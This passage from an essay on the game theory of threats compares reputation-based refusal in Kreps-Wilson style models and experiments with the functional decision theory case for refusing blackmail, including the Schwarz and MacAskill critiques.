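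| Target resolute (p) | Threatener resolute (q) | b | What happens at the start | Ordinary target's expected share of its best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 1/2 | Threatener gives in with probability 75% | 75% |
| 4% | 20% | 1/2 | Both continue | 0 |
| 4% | 40% | 1/2 | Target yields with probability 75% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | Threatener gives in with probability 97% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4/5 | Target yields with probability 97% | 0 |

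The last two rows show that when both sides start with equal reputations, the side with more to win for each unit it loses has the advantage. A target that stands to win a lot will keep refusing even if the threatener rarely gives in. The threatener therefore gives in rarely, so the target learns little about its type from each new threat, and the threatener's reputation grows slowly. To compete equally, the threatener needs a better reputation than the target at the start.

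Lengthening the series no longer helps the target, because it also increases what the threatener can win. Kreps and Wilson point out that halving the length of the contest halves the payoffs and makes everything happen twice as fast, but changes nothing else.

### What the target can still secure

The general guarantee for patient players also needs re-examining, because it relied on opponents who each play once and so choose the best immediate reply to the move they expect. A long-lived opponent may choose a different reply because it fears what would happen later.

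*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives an example in which the second player knows exactly what the first will do next. The second player's best reply would give both players 10. But in every second round it chooses a reply that gives it 9 and hurts the first player, because there is a 10% chance that the first player would punish any break in this pattern forever. The second player earns about 9.5 per round by keeping to the pattern and would earn at most 9.1 by breaking it. The first player may end up with little more than 1 per round.

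This fear has no basis in the threat game. A threatener can always get 0 by holding back, so the target cannot force it below that. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1993) defines a game of conflicting interests as one in which the action to which one player would most like to commit holds the other to its minimax payoff, the lowest that an opponent can force on it. In such games, if the first player might be committed to that action, it gets at least its commitment payoff in any Nash equilibrium as its discount factor approaches 1. For a target of threats, this payoff is a.

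But the target has to be much more patient than the threatener. Suppose b is 1/2. A threatener that plays once needs a 50% chance that the target will yield. For a threatener that plays repeatedly, one success could lead to success in every later encounter, which would be worth 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. It loses only 1/2 if the target refuses, so a 1 in 11 chance that the target will yield is enough. Each refusal raises the threatener's belief that the target is resolute by a factor of only 1.1, instead of 2. The table shows the effect for p0 = 1/1000 and a = 2. It applies the standard payoffs and is not a published result.

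| Threatener's discount factor | Most threats the target must refuse | Target's d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plays once) | 9 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 0.985 |
| 0.99 | 694 | 0.998 |

Constant refusal guarantees a payoff above 0 when patience exceeds the value in the last column. Getting a payoff close to *a* takes still more patience. Schmidt reports that when the two sides are comparably patient, some equilibria leave the first player clearly short of its commitment payoff.

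Schmidt also considers the case where each side is unsure of the other's type. A very patient target's guarantee then depends on how likely the threatener is to be ordinary. If that probability is 95%, the guarantee approaches 0.95 × 2 - 0.05 × 1, or 1.85. But the chain-store game is one of conflicting interests for the entrant too, since the entrant would like to commit to entering every time. A threatener who is patient enough therefore has a similar guarantee against a less patient target. The two guarantees cannot both apply at once, so the outcome depends on the players' relative patience and their initial doubts about each other.

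Outside games of conflicting interests, the guarantee is usually weaker. Thomas, Cripps and Schmidt (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, find the best lower limit on the player's payoff that holds whatever other types the opponent suspects. The player must again be very patient compared with its opponent. It can then count on a reply that gives the opponent at least its minimax payoff, but this may be the one the player likes least of such replies. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, the limit is 9/4, while the player's commitment payoff is 3.

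This could matter to a target that has other dealings with the threatener. Suppose the target could cut off trade and leave the threatener with -0.2 per encounter, whatever the threatener did. The threatener might then keep making threats 40% of the time, losing 0.2 per encounter on average, for fear that stopping would lead to something worse. The target's guarantee would fall from 2 to 0.6 × 2 - 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. An extra way to punish the threatener can therefore reduce what the target is sure to gain from refusing.

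### When both sides are equally patient

Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, study endless series of games, including the chain-store game, in which both players have the same discount factor. If the target is the only player who might be resolute, it gets nearly its highest possible payoff in every equilibrium of the kind they consider, as the discount factor approaches 1. This result is more favourable than Schmidt's because they assume that other fixed rules are unlikely, or that the opponent can learn to recognise them quickly.

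The target loses this guarantee if the threatener might be resolute too. *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2013) shows that as encounters become more frequent, play in every equilibrium approaches the only equilibrium of a continuous war of attrition, the kind of contest Kreps and Wilson found. With the standard payoffs and equal patience, the endless version has the same curve as theirs, so the starting beliefs in the first table lead to the same shares.

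### Deciding whether to keep refusing

Against a single patient rival, a causal reasoner's refusals may thus start a damaging fight instead of preventing one. When only the target had a reputation, an ordinary target with many encounters ahead clearly preferred refusing. On the curve, it is indifferent between refusing and yielding, even taking its reputation into account and however many encounters remain.

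Real threateners won't follow the equilibrium exactly, so the target has to estimate the chance that this one gives in now. It should refuse again if that chance is greater than 1/(at). With a = 2 and 50 encounters left, that threshold is 1%. The target should ignore what it has already lost, since its reply cannot change that. Earlier rounds matter only as evidence, and a threatener that has persisted through many refusals is more likely to be resolute.

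The target's prospects are much better if each threatener appears only once. Kreps and Wilson also consider a series of threateners who all have the same payoffs, which the target doesn't know. An ordinary threatener has no later encounters in which to benefit from seeming resolute, so the first one nearly always holds back. An ordinary target may still refuse the first few threats, to stop ordinary threateners from posing as resolute ones. But there is no long war of attrition, because only the target has a reputation to protect.

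Threateners who return only occasionally are an intermediate case. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) suggests that a model in which one player is more patient can represent a player who meets many identical opponents in turn, each of whom sees all earlier play. Suppose twenty threateners take turns and everyone gives the next encounter a weight of 0.99. The target's next encounter has that weight, but a threatener's own next turn comes twenty encounters later and has a weight of only 0.82. The target loses this advantage in patience if the twenty belong to one organisation that shares their gains and losses, because the target then faces a single long-lived threatener.

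A more patient target can also win a contest that it would otherwise lose. In an endless war of attrition, c is proportional to the target's discount rate divided by the threatener's. If the target's rate is a tenth of the threatener's, c falls from 0.5 to 0.05. With p at 4% and q at 40%, the target had the weaker reputation when both sides were equally patient, and it yielded at the start with probability 75%. With c at 0.05, the threatener instead yields at the start with probability 53%. More patience could raise this to at most 60%, because a resolute threatener never yields.

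## Testing the calculation against experiments and real threats

A causal reasoner should refuse a threat for the sake of its reputation only if real threateners respond to its record, and a model cannot show whether they do. Economists have tested whether people respond to such records by paying them to play short series of encounters in a laboratory. Evidence from real threats is harder to interpret because the threats that a reputation prevents are never made, so researchers cannot count them.

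### Borrowers who repay to keep their credit

An early test used loans instead of threats. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988), each borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to make a loan, and the borrower then repaid it or defaulted. The experimenters set the payoffs so that most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but a known share earned more by repaying. An ordinary borrower could repay early loans to pass for one who preferred to repay, just as an ordinary target refuses early threats to pass for a resolute one.

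David Schmidt's doctoral thesis *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994) reanalyses the data and gives the payoffs for the sessions in which a third of borrowers preferred to repay.

| Outcome | Ordinary borrower | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 60 | 40 |
| Loan in default | 150 | -100 |

A lender gains by lending only if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or 79%. This probability corresponds to b in the threat game, so Kreps and Wilson's thresholds apply with b = 0.79. They imply that an ordinary borrower should repay for certain in the first three periods and then default with increasing probability.

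Subjects roughly followed this pattern. Defaults became more common in almost every successive period, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than the theory predicts. Lenders also occasionally lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which in theory they should never do.

Camerer and Weigelt suggest that lenders arrived with a "homemade" belief that 17% of the ordinary borrowers would behave as if they preferred to repay. Adding these to the announced third of borrowers who did prefer to repay raises the starting belief to about 44%, which increases the number of periods in which repayment is certain from three to four. They got almost the same estimate from sessions in which a tenth of borrowers preferred to repay and from sessions in which none did.

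The estimate is less secure than this agreement makes it look, because it depends on the first period in which many borrowers defaulted and ignores most of the data. David Schmidt fitted several models to the data from every period and found that no single amount of homemade belief or error fitted all the experimental designs.

Still, some such belief seems necessary. In the sessions where no borrower preferred to repay, the standard theory predicts no loans. David Schmidt finds that, without homemade beliefs, the theory fits these sessions no better than if every move had been random. With them, he has to treat only 48% of moves as random in the first third of the sessions and 19% in the last third. Selten's argument failed here even though the experimenters had given nobody a reason to doubt the borrowers' payoffs.

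A later experiment that David Schmidt describes exposed a different weakness in the theory by lowering the borrower's payoff from defaulting. Oddly, the theory predicts that lenders who are indifferent will then lend less often, even though the borrower is less tempted to cheat, and that the borrower's conduct will stay the same. This is because these lenders should lend just often enough to keep the borrower indifferent too. After a repayment, they should lend with probability 90/140, or 64%, if the payoff from defaulting is 150, and 40/90, or 44%, if it is 100. In the experiment, lenders did not lend less often and borrowers' conduct did change, and homemade beliefs cannot explain why. A target should therefore trust the theory's broad pattern more than its exact probabilities for indifferent players.

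The lending game also differs from a threat because observers see a trusted borrower's good conduct each time it repays, but they learn nothing about a target that nobody threatens.

### Chain stores in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game itself. A monopolist met a different entrant in each of eight periods. "Weak" monopolists, like the ordinary type, earned more in a single period by acquiescing, while "strong" ones always earned more by fighting.

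Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant. They did so even in sessions without any strong monopolists, so deterrence didn't collapse in the way Selten's argument implies it should when the last period is known. But Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more exact predictions, and David Schmidt reports that allowing for homemade beliefs would not make those predictions fit the results.

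Resistance also lasted a long time. Half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet backed down fought in the second-last period. The theoretical limit depends on b, which the payoffs imply is just under 0.8. At that value, Kreps and Wilson's solution allows an ordinary target to refuse the second-last threat with a probability of up to about 44%, so the observed half is only slightly too high.

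Selten's competitors were all strangers to one another, but experiments have also tested opponents who return. *Information value and externalities in reputation building* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling, 2011) compared one long-run opponent with a series of short-run ones. In the basic theory the two should behave alike, but the long-run opponents challenged significantly more often in both a chain-store game and a buyer-seller game. They could use what they learned from a challenge in later periods, whereas a short-run opponent would have been gathering information for others. A target may therefore face more tests from a threatener who keeps returning, even before that threatener has any reputation of its own.

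### Four entrants or eight

If people refuse threats to deter later ones, they should refuse more readily when they expect more of them. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested this by varying the number of entrants. They recruited subjects through a Princeton University laboratory and assigned them to be entrants or defenders. Some groups played with four entrants and others with eight, and each group played its game four times.

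A defender received 300 points if nobody entered. An uncommitted defender, which corresponds to the ordinary type, received 160 for acquiescing and 70 for fighting. One defender in three was committed and did better by fighting. Entrants knew these odds and saw how the defender had answered every earlier challenge, but they didn't know which type it was.

On the standard scale, a is 140/90, or about 1.56. An indifferent entrant should therefore stay out 64% of the time and enter 36%. The table compares Tingley and Walter's predictions with what their subjects did.

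| Behaviour | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First of eight entrants enters | Never | Large majority |
| First of four entrants enters | 36% | Over 80% |
| Uncommitted defender fights the first of eight | Always | Less than half the time |
| Uncommitted defender fights the first of four | Sometimes | Less than half the time |
| Uncommitted defender fights in a one-shot game | Never | 8% |

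Defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than defenders facing four. Entrants did behave as predicted, but only slightly: in the second and third periods, they entered a little more often in the shorter, four-entrant game.

In the short game, however, behaviour was closer to Kreps and Wilson's theory than it seems from the 36% figure. Tingley and Walter predict that an uncommitted defender facing eight entrants will be certain to fight only the first three. With a prior of 1/3, this is true only if b is between 0.76 and 0.80. The first of four entrants should then be certain to enter, because 1/3 is below b⁴. Only later entrants, whom a fight has left indifferent between entering and staying out, should enter 36% of the time. The defender should fight the first entrant with a probability between 47% and 64%, which is close to what the subjects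 did.

The calculation clearly failed in the long game, where early defenders should have been safe from challenge but hardly any were. Subjects in both games behaved as if few encounters lay ahead. This gives a target good reason to doubt that a long future will deter its first threatener.

### What a record was worth

Entrants challenged more often when they had seen the defender back down. From the third period onwards, a defender who had never backed down deterred many entrants, and entry eventually fell to roughly the predicted level.

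Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period but more in later ones. This comparison could be misleading, since subjects who understood the game better may have been more likely both to fight early and to play well later. The entrants' behaviour is better evidence. They knew nothing about each defender except its record, so the record must have caused them to treat defenders differently.

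Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Some explained afterwards that backing down earned 160 points and fighting only 70, without mentioning later entrants. Others fought almost every time. Entrants therefore had good reason to test a defender in the first period, because the defender's response showed which group it probably belonged to.

Experience helped only partly. Defenders fought the first entrant more often as they repeated the game, but by the fourth repetition those facing eight entrants still backed down about half the time. Entrants' behaviour hardly changed. Defenders also kept fighting until the second-last period, longer than they should in theory, and experience didn't correct this. Tingley and Walter suggest that late mistakes led to smaller losses and so were harder to notice. Some subjects may also have disliked looking weak.

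Entrants may have had motives besides their own points. An entrant who stayed out got 95 points while the defender got 300, and some subjects complained that the game favoured defenders. A challenge, even a failed one, made the two players' earnings less unequal. A visibly prosperous target may face the same resentment from threateners, which would make b higher than their material gains alone would.

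*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) assumes that short-run players learn from past play rather than reasoning their way to the equilibrium, and that some long-run players realise this and "teach" them. A defender fights to change what later entrants expect, which is the ordinary causal reason for refusing a threat. The paper uses one-shot games to measure how many people are honest or aggressive by nature, then predicts behaviour in 28 sessions of eight-period games.

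The model fitted about 25,000 observations modestly better than a standard model in which players make errors, but are less likely to make those that would lose them more. The estimates suggest that most players understood how others learned, and that more did so with experience. Players' stated beliefs about one another were also very accurate. This supports Selten's guess that people act on experience, but also suggests that a target cannot expect experienced threateners to misjudge it for long.

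### A sugar company's price wars

Outside the laboratory, the closest evidence comes from markets. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) examines the American sugar industry between 1887 and 1914. The dominant firm, the American Sugar Refining Company, fought price wars after two major episodes of entry by new competitors.

Competition lowers prices after a new firm enters a market, so low prices alone don't prove that an existing firm is fighting. Genesove and Mullin therefore compared prices with marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. They also estimated the smallest profit margin that ordinary competition would have produced, and found that actual margins were lower. They concluded that the company was deliberately taking losses to hurt its rivals.

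The price wars strengthened the company's reputation for being willing to fight. Their clearest effect was to make entrants and small competitors cheaper to buy. They may also have discouraged rivals from building new capacity, but this is harder to establish because nobody can observe the refineries that rivals would otherwise have built. The company fought only when doing so was relatively cheap. This fits the rule that a target should weigh its present loss against later gains, although a causal reasoner that merely disliked large losses would behave the same way.

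### Why deterred threats distort the evidence

Records of real threats mostly omit the occasions when a reputation worked best, because no threat was made. Suppose 100 potential challengers face states known to refuse, and another 100 face states known to yield. All of the second group make threats, but only 20 of the first group do, which leaves 120 crises for a historian to find. In the 20 that involve a state known to refuse, the challenger went ahead despite the state's reputation. If the historian studied only those 20, reputation would seem to have had no influence, although it prevented four out of five threats.

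The 20 challengers who went ahead are also unusual. They probably had more to gain, less to lose or a reason to think the state would yield this time. Their crises may be more violent than the others, so a reputation for refusing can look harmful in the record even while it protects the state.

A better study would include cases in which nobody made a threat, by listing everyone who could have made one and comparing how many did. Researchers would have to judge who belongs on that list. If it includes countries with no quarrel and no means of fighting, reputation will appear to have prevented threats that nobody considered.

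The other main difficulty is that targets which refuse threats differ from targets which yield, and listing the quiet cases doesn't remove it. Suppose strong states refuse threats and have a 10% chance of facing another within five years, while weak states yield and have a 30% chance. The threefold difference might come entirely from strength, which challengers can see without looking at anyone's record, rather than from yielding. Comparing states of similar strength helps, as does comparing the same state before and after it yields. But a state may yield because it has just become weaker, and that weakness could then invite the next challenge.

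### Separatists

Governments that face several discontented regions resemble the chain store, because conceding independence or autonomy to one may encourage the others. Barbara Walter, who later ran the experiment with four and eight entrants, found in *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) that governments with a reputation for toughness could deter later separatists.

To attribute this to reputation, we must rule out that tough governments were simply stronger. One way to test the theory is to compare governments that face different numbers of potential later separatists. That number changes how much a government gains by deterring them, but does not directly change the value of the region now in dispute. A government with many restive regions should therefore be more willing to fight the first to seek independence than a similar government with only one restive region.

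Similar governments are hard to find, though. Tingley and Walter point out that a country facing four potential aggressors would differ from one facing eight in too many other ways. A state with many minorities may have a different history, army and constitution from a state with few, and any of these might explain why it fights. In the laboratory, experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the number of challengers. Doubling that number didn't make defenders resist more, which counts against the theory.

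Walter's finding about governments and the experiment both support the claim that toughness can deter later challengers. The experiment gives much less support to the claim that targets become tougher because more challengers are waiting. That doesn't refute Walter's finding, since a government can consult advisers and has far more at stake than a student.

### Disputes between states

Political scientists disagree about whether backing down in one dispute hurts a state in the next. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), and Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), doubt that it does. In Tingley and Walter's summary, the two found that reputations had no apparent influence on how leaders behaved, even when leaders believed they would. Leaders who had backed down in an earlier crisis did not seem to suffer for it. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo conclude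 that past resolve does matter.

Both sides could be partly right, because reputation can affect whether a dispute begins without affecting how it develops. A challenger that takes a state's record seriously may never start a crisis. If it does start one, it has already allowed for the record, and its leaders will discuss what is new, such as troop movements or the state's interest in the territory. Evidence about deliberations during crises can therefore miss reputation's effect on which states face a crisis.

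The sceptics' evidence still applies to a target already in a crisis, because a refusal will not deter leaders who discount their opponents' past conduct. The disagreement therefore matters most for x, the amount by which one refusal lowers the chance of a later threat. A real reputation could still lower that chance too little to justify the loss from refusing.

The laboratory result supports the view that records matter, but under conditions that states rarely meet. Every entrant saw the full record, faced the same choice as its predecessors and knew that the defender's payoffs had not changed. Tingley and Walter define a reputation for resolve as a belief that a player will fight again "given a sufficiently similar situation". Real disputes differ in the territory, allies and leaders involved, so a later challenger can often find a reason to think the earlier case was different.

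### Hostage takers and ransomware groups

Reputation is also hard to measure in ransom cases, because it may belong to a group of targets. Kidnappers may know a hostage's nationality but not how the family would respond, and criminals who lock a company's files may know its industry but not its policy on paying.

Suppose b is 1/2 and 40 out of 100 companies would refuse to pay, but attackers cannot tell which ones. The chance of a refusal is 40%, so they attack every company. Companies that refuse suffer as many attacks as companies that pay, and a study comparing the two would find that refusing gives no protection. If a ban on payments raised the share that refuse to 60%, attacking would no longer be worthwhile and every company would be safe. A study could detect that effect only by comparing whole groups, or the same group before and after the ban.

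The same example shows why an individual company might pay even if refusal would protect the group. Its refusal moves the attackers' estimate by only one percentage point, and most of any benefit goes to other companies. A causal reasoner that cares only about itself therefore has little reason to bear the loss. A government deciding for all 100 companies has much more reason to refuse, since it counts the gains to all of them. The same is true when it sets a policy for all of its citizens who might be taken hostage.

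Comparisons between groups can also mislead. Attackers may move from a country that bans payments to one that doesn't, so the fall in attacks in the first country would exaggerate the ban's total benefit. Companies that pay illegally may also stop reporting attacks, which would reduce recorded attacks even if real ones did not fall. Comparisons of hostage policies also need to account for the number of people exposed. If two countries each have ten citizens kidnapped in a region, but one has 1,000 people there and the other 5,000, counting only kidnappings would make the two policies look equally successful, even though the first country's rate is five times as high.

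Some hostage takers want publicity or revenge more than money. Refusal cannot deter those whose b is above 1, so a study that mixes them with kidnappers who only want a ransom will understate how much refusal deters the kidnappers. Separating attacks by motive before comparing policies helps, although the motives may be clear only after the event.

### Last, largest and unseen threats

The experimental results largely match the theory for last threats. Only 8% of uncommitted defenders fought in a one-shot game, and most defenders who had fought earlier entrants gave in to the final one. Knowing the last period in advance weakened earlier deterrence much less than Selten's argument predicts. A threatener may still meet strong resistance in the second-last encounter, but if it can make its threat the last one, it should usually expect the target to yield.

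We can learn almost nothing from the experiments about unusually large threats, because every encounter in a series had the same tiny stakes. Tingley and Walter paid $2 for 4,000 points, so an uncommitted defender lost less than five cents by fighting and gained seven cents for each entrant who stayed away. The sugar company's behaviour offers a hint, since it fought only when fighting was cheap, but it never had to choose between yielding and destruction. These results therefore don't show how often people would accept a ruinous loss to deter later threats.

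Evidence on unseen refusals is mostly indirect. Entrants in the experiment with four and eight challengers saw the complete record, so the experiment didn't test how deterrence weakens when some replies are hidden. One subject explained giving in at the end by saying that "no one's going to see the results of your action", but in the final period there was also nobody left to deter. An experiment could separate these two explanations by hiding a reply in the middle of a series, while later entrants are still to come.

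None of these experiments used actual threats, and people may react differently to an extortionist than to a competitor even when the payoffs are identical. Anger could make them refuse a final or secret threat when they would have accepted the same loss in business, and fear could make them give in even when their reputation gave them good reason to refuse.

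## Comparing reputation with refusing as a matter of policy

A causal reasoner with the standard payoffs yields to a threat when its reply won't affect what later threateners do. An agent using functional decision theory may refuse the same threat, because the threatener decided whether to make it by predicting the agent's reply. This reason for refusing doesn't depend on reputation, so it can apply even to a threat that will never recur and that nobody else will hear about.

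### How a predicted refusal prevents a threat

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to both her and her victim if it became public. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts the victim will pay.

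A causal reasoner who receives the demand pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program.

A functional decision theorist compares two other possibilities: that its decision procedure leads it to pay when such a demand arrives, and that it leads it to refuse. The blackmailer bases its prediction on an accurate model of this procedure, so the prediction differs between the two cases. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. If the agent's procedure leads to payment, the demand almost certainly arrives and the agent loses $1,000, whereas if it leads to refusal, the demand almost certainly never arrives. The agent therefore refuses,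 even after receiving the demand.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), which is less than the $1,000 payment. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the average loss would exceed $1,000 and the agent would pay. Functional decision theory therefore doesn't imply that an agent should refuse every threat.

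### What the threatener's prediction depends on

A threatener can predict accurately without giving the target this reason to refuse. Suppose 95 of 100 companies pay when threatened. A threatener who assumes that every company will pay is right 95% of the time, but threatens the five that refuse just as often as the others, so their policy doesn't protect them. Refusing as a policy helps only if threateners can tell, at least roughly, who would refuse.

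*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes a similar distinction in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. A predictor that relies on the agent's age, sex and education would make the same prediction even if someone changed the agent's decision theory. One that also observes the agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity might detect the change and remain accurate. Similarly, a blackmailer who chooses victims by their income isn't responding to how they make decisions, but one who studies how they reason may be.

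The case is less clear when a threatener relies on how other targets have behaved. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that functional decision theory might apply even then. Those earlier targets also had decision procedures, so an agent that imagines its own procedure giving a different result might also have to imagine those targets acting differently.

The theory doesn't yet settle such questions. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out what would follow if a procedure gave a result it doesn't give. For example, it is unclear whether an agent whose procedure would refuse a demand for $1,000 can assume, when it considers paying a demand for $1, that it would still refuse the larger one. If it can't, Schwarz points out, it may choose an act in one situation because of the advantages of a different act in another. The case for refusing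 is therefore clearest when the threatener has a detailed model of this particular target facing this particular threat.

### From a long series to a single secret threat

The table compares what the two theories imply for different kinds of threat, assuming that every threat is committed and that the target has the standard payoffs.

| Threat | Causal reasoner | Functional decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
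| Part of a long series in which later threateners see each reply | Refuses if the deterrence is worth the loss | Refuses for the same reason, and also if threateners predict well |
| Known to be the last in a series | Yields | Refuses if the threatener predicts well |
| One-shot | Yields | Refuses if the threatener predicts well |
| Nobody else learns of it | Yields, unless the same threatener may return | Refuses if the threatener predicts well |
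| Part of a series from threateners who study the target but ignore its record | Yields | Refuses if the threateners predict well |
| One-shot, from a threatener who makes no prediction | Yields | Yields |

In a long public series of games, a causal reasoner and a functional decision theorist can both refuse threats to deter later ones, since both care about the effects of their acts. The functional decision theorist has a further reason to refuse, which is that the threatener predicts its choice, and this reason doesn't disappear as the series nears its end.

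This further reason can block Selten's argument about the twenty towns. If the last competitor could accurately predict that the store would fight, that competitor would stay out, and so would each earlier competitor who could make the same prediction.

Keeping a threat secret removes the causal reasoner's reason to refuse, because reputation depends on what people learn after the target replies. A functional decision theorist still has a reason to refuse, because the threatener predicts the reply before making the threat.

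A causal reasoner can be defenceless even in a long series of threats. Suppose ten threateners are still to come, and each will study how the reasoner makes decisions but not its record. Refusing the present threat won't change what they find, so the reasoner yields, and all ten can predict that it will yield to them too. It could avoid this only by changing how it makes decisions before they arrive.

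Targets that refuse as a matter of policy look the same to a threatener as Kreps and Wilson's resolute type, so even a few of them can protect ordinary causal reasoners in a long series.

### Schwarz's one-dollar demand

Schwarz considers someone who would be ruined if an indiscretion became public, and who can keep it secret by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory implies that they should refuse if the blackmailer predicts well enough, because people who would refuse are unlikely to receive the demand. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the demand has already arrived.

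In his example, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse might receive the demand. The victim will never face a similar situation again, so reputation plays no part.

*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that the comparison is irrelevant because agents who follow functional decision theory never end up in this situation. But Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer can make mistakes, so the reply can claim only that such agents rarely do.

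A commenter on Schwarz's post raises a better objection. If the blackmailer sometimes makes demands regardless of how the victim would respond, functional decision theory implies that the victim should pay when the demand is small enough. Schwarz agrees that the answer depends on how reliable she is, but says the theory would still recommend refusing if she were reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, she would have to blackmail fewer than about one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. His example therefore requires a blackmailer far more accurate than any real one is likely to be.

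The philosopher Will MacAskill states the principle behind this kind of objection, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, an agent who knows for certain what each available act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome. Schwarz's victim knows that paying means losing $1 and refusing means ruin, so they should pay according to the principle.

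Defenders of functional decision theory can point to a case where the principle looks less attractive. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes, you are dying in the desert with no money. A driver who is almost perfect at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once there, you gain nothing by paying, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep the money. But if you were someone who would keep it, the driver would almost certainly have left you in the desert.

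Critics of functional decision theory use a case adapted from one of MacAskill's. You have to take one of two transparent boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left holds a live bomb that will kill you painfully. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the live bomb there because it expected you to choose the right box. The theory implies that you should take the left box and die, because an agent who would do so almost always finds the left box empty.

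These examples support opposing views, and neither proves that a theory is correct. Schwarz concedes that he sees no neutral premises from which either side could prove its judgement about the $1 demand right.

### Which average matters

The main argument for refusing is that people who would refuse do better on average than people who would pay. Suppose a target loses 1 if it pays, 9 if it refuses, and nothing if it isn't threatened. Let q now be the probability that the threatener correctly predicts the target's reply, and suppose q is the same for targets who would pay and targets who would refuse. The threatener makes a threat only if it predicts that the target will pay.

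A target that would pay receives the threat with probability q, so it loses q on average. A target that would refuse receives the threat only when the threatener makes a mistake, so its average loss is 9(1 - q). Refusing is therefore the better policy if

9(1 - q) < q,

which means that q must be above 0.9.

If q is 0.95, the threatener threatens 950 out of 1,000 people who would pay, and each loses 1, for a total of 950. It also threatens 50 out of 1,000 people who would refuse, and each loses 9, for a total of 450. The people who would refuse therefore lose less than half as much as a group, but each of them who is threatened loses nine times as much as a threatened person who pays.

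Both sides can accept these figures. Defenders of functional decision theory compare the two groups of 1,000, while Schwarz compares the 50 with the 950. In the comments on his post, he agrees that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well its choices turn out across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, paying is better every time a threat arrives.

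Defenders of functional decision theory object that this test ignores the theory's main benefit, fewer threats. The target's decision procedure affects how often it faces the choice, so comparing only people who face it leaves out 950 cases in which the policy of refusing succeeded.

*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* grants that some kinds of agent do better on average, but replies that this benefit is irrelevant because decision theory is about which choice is rational, not what kind of agent to be. Someone who has received a blackmail letter needs to know what to do now, and the fact that other people never received one doesn't help answer that.

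The average can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether it is the right measure. A comment on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* quotes Caspar Oesterheld, who argues there is no agreed way to measure which decision theory performs better. He suspects that choosing a measure is as hard as choosing a theory.

An average also depends on which situations the agent is likely to meet. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, imagines a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem and nothing to those who would take only one. Functional decision theorists would take one box in the original problem, so they would get nothing. A similar predictor could reward everyone who would pay blackmail. If such predictors were common enough, being disposed to refuse would be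 a disadvantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases of this kind because they judge theories by "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem itself. Schwarz replies that Newcomb's original problem also rewards a disposition, so he sees no reason to call one problem fairer than the other. A commenter answers more practically that people often reward others for being trustworthy but rarely for being untrustworthy. That seems right about ordinary life, where blackmailers certainly outnumber people who reward paying blackmail. But it means that the advantage of refusing depends on what our world is like and doesn't hold in every possible environment.

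*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to explain the deadlock by separating the question of whether to commit to refusing from the question of whether refusing is rational at the time. Both sides agree that someone who could bind themselves in advance to refuse a good predictor should do so. The essay proposes a general commitment to act as one would have wished to bind oneself, and argues that this leads to the same acts as functional decision theory. Someone who has made the commitment refuses out of loyalty to it, and need not claim that refusing is rational at the time.

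This narrows the disagreement. A causal reasoner can approve of a commitment to refuse and still have no reason to keep it when the threat arrives, unless making the commitment has changed what it wants or can do. A functional decision theorist needs no such change, because it treats its present choice as the same one the threatener predicted.

### A target that would rather defy the threatener

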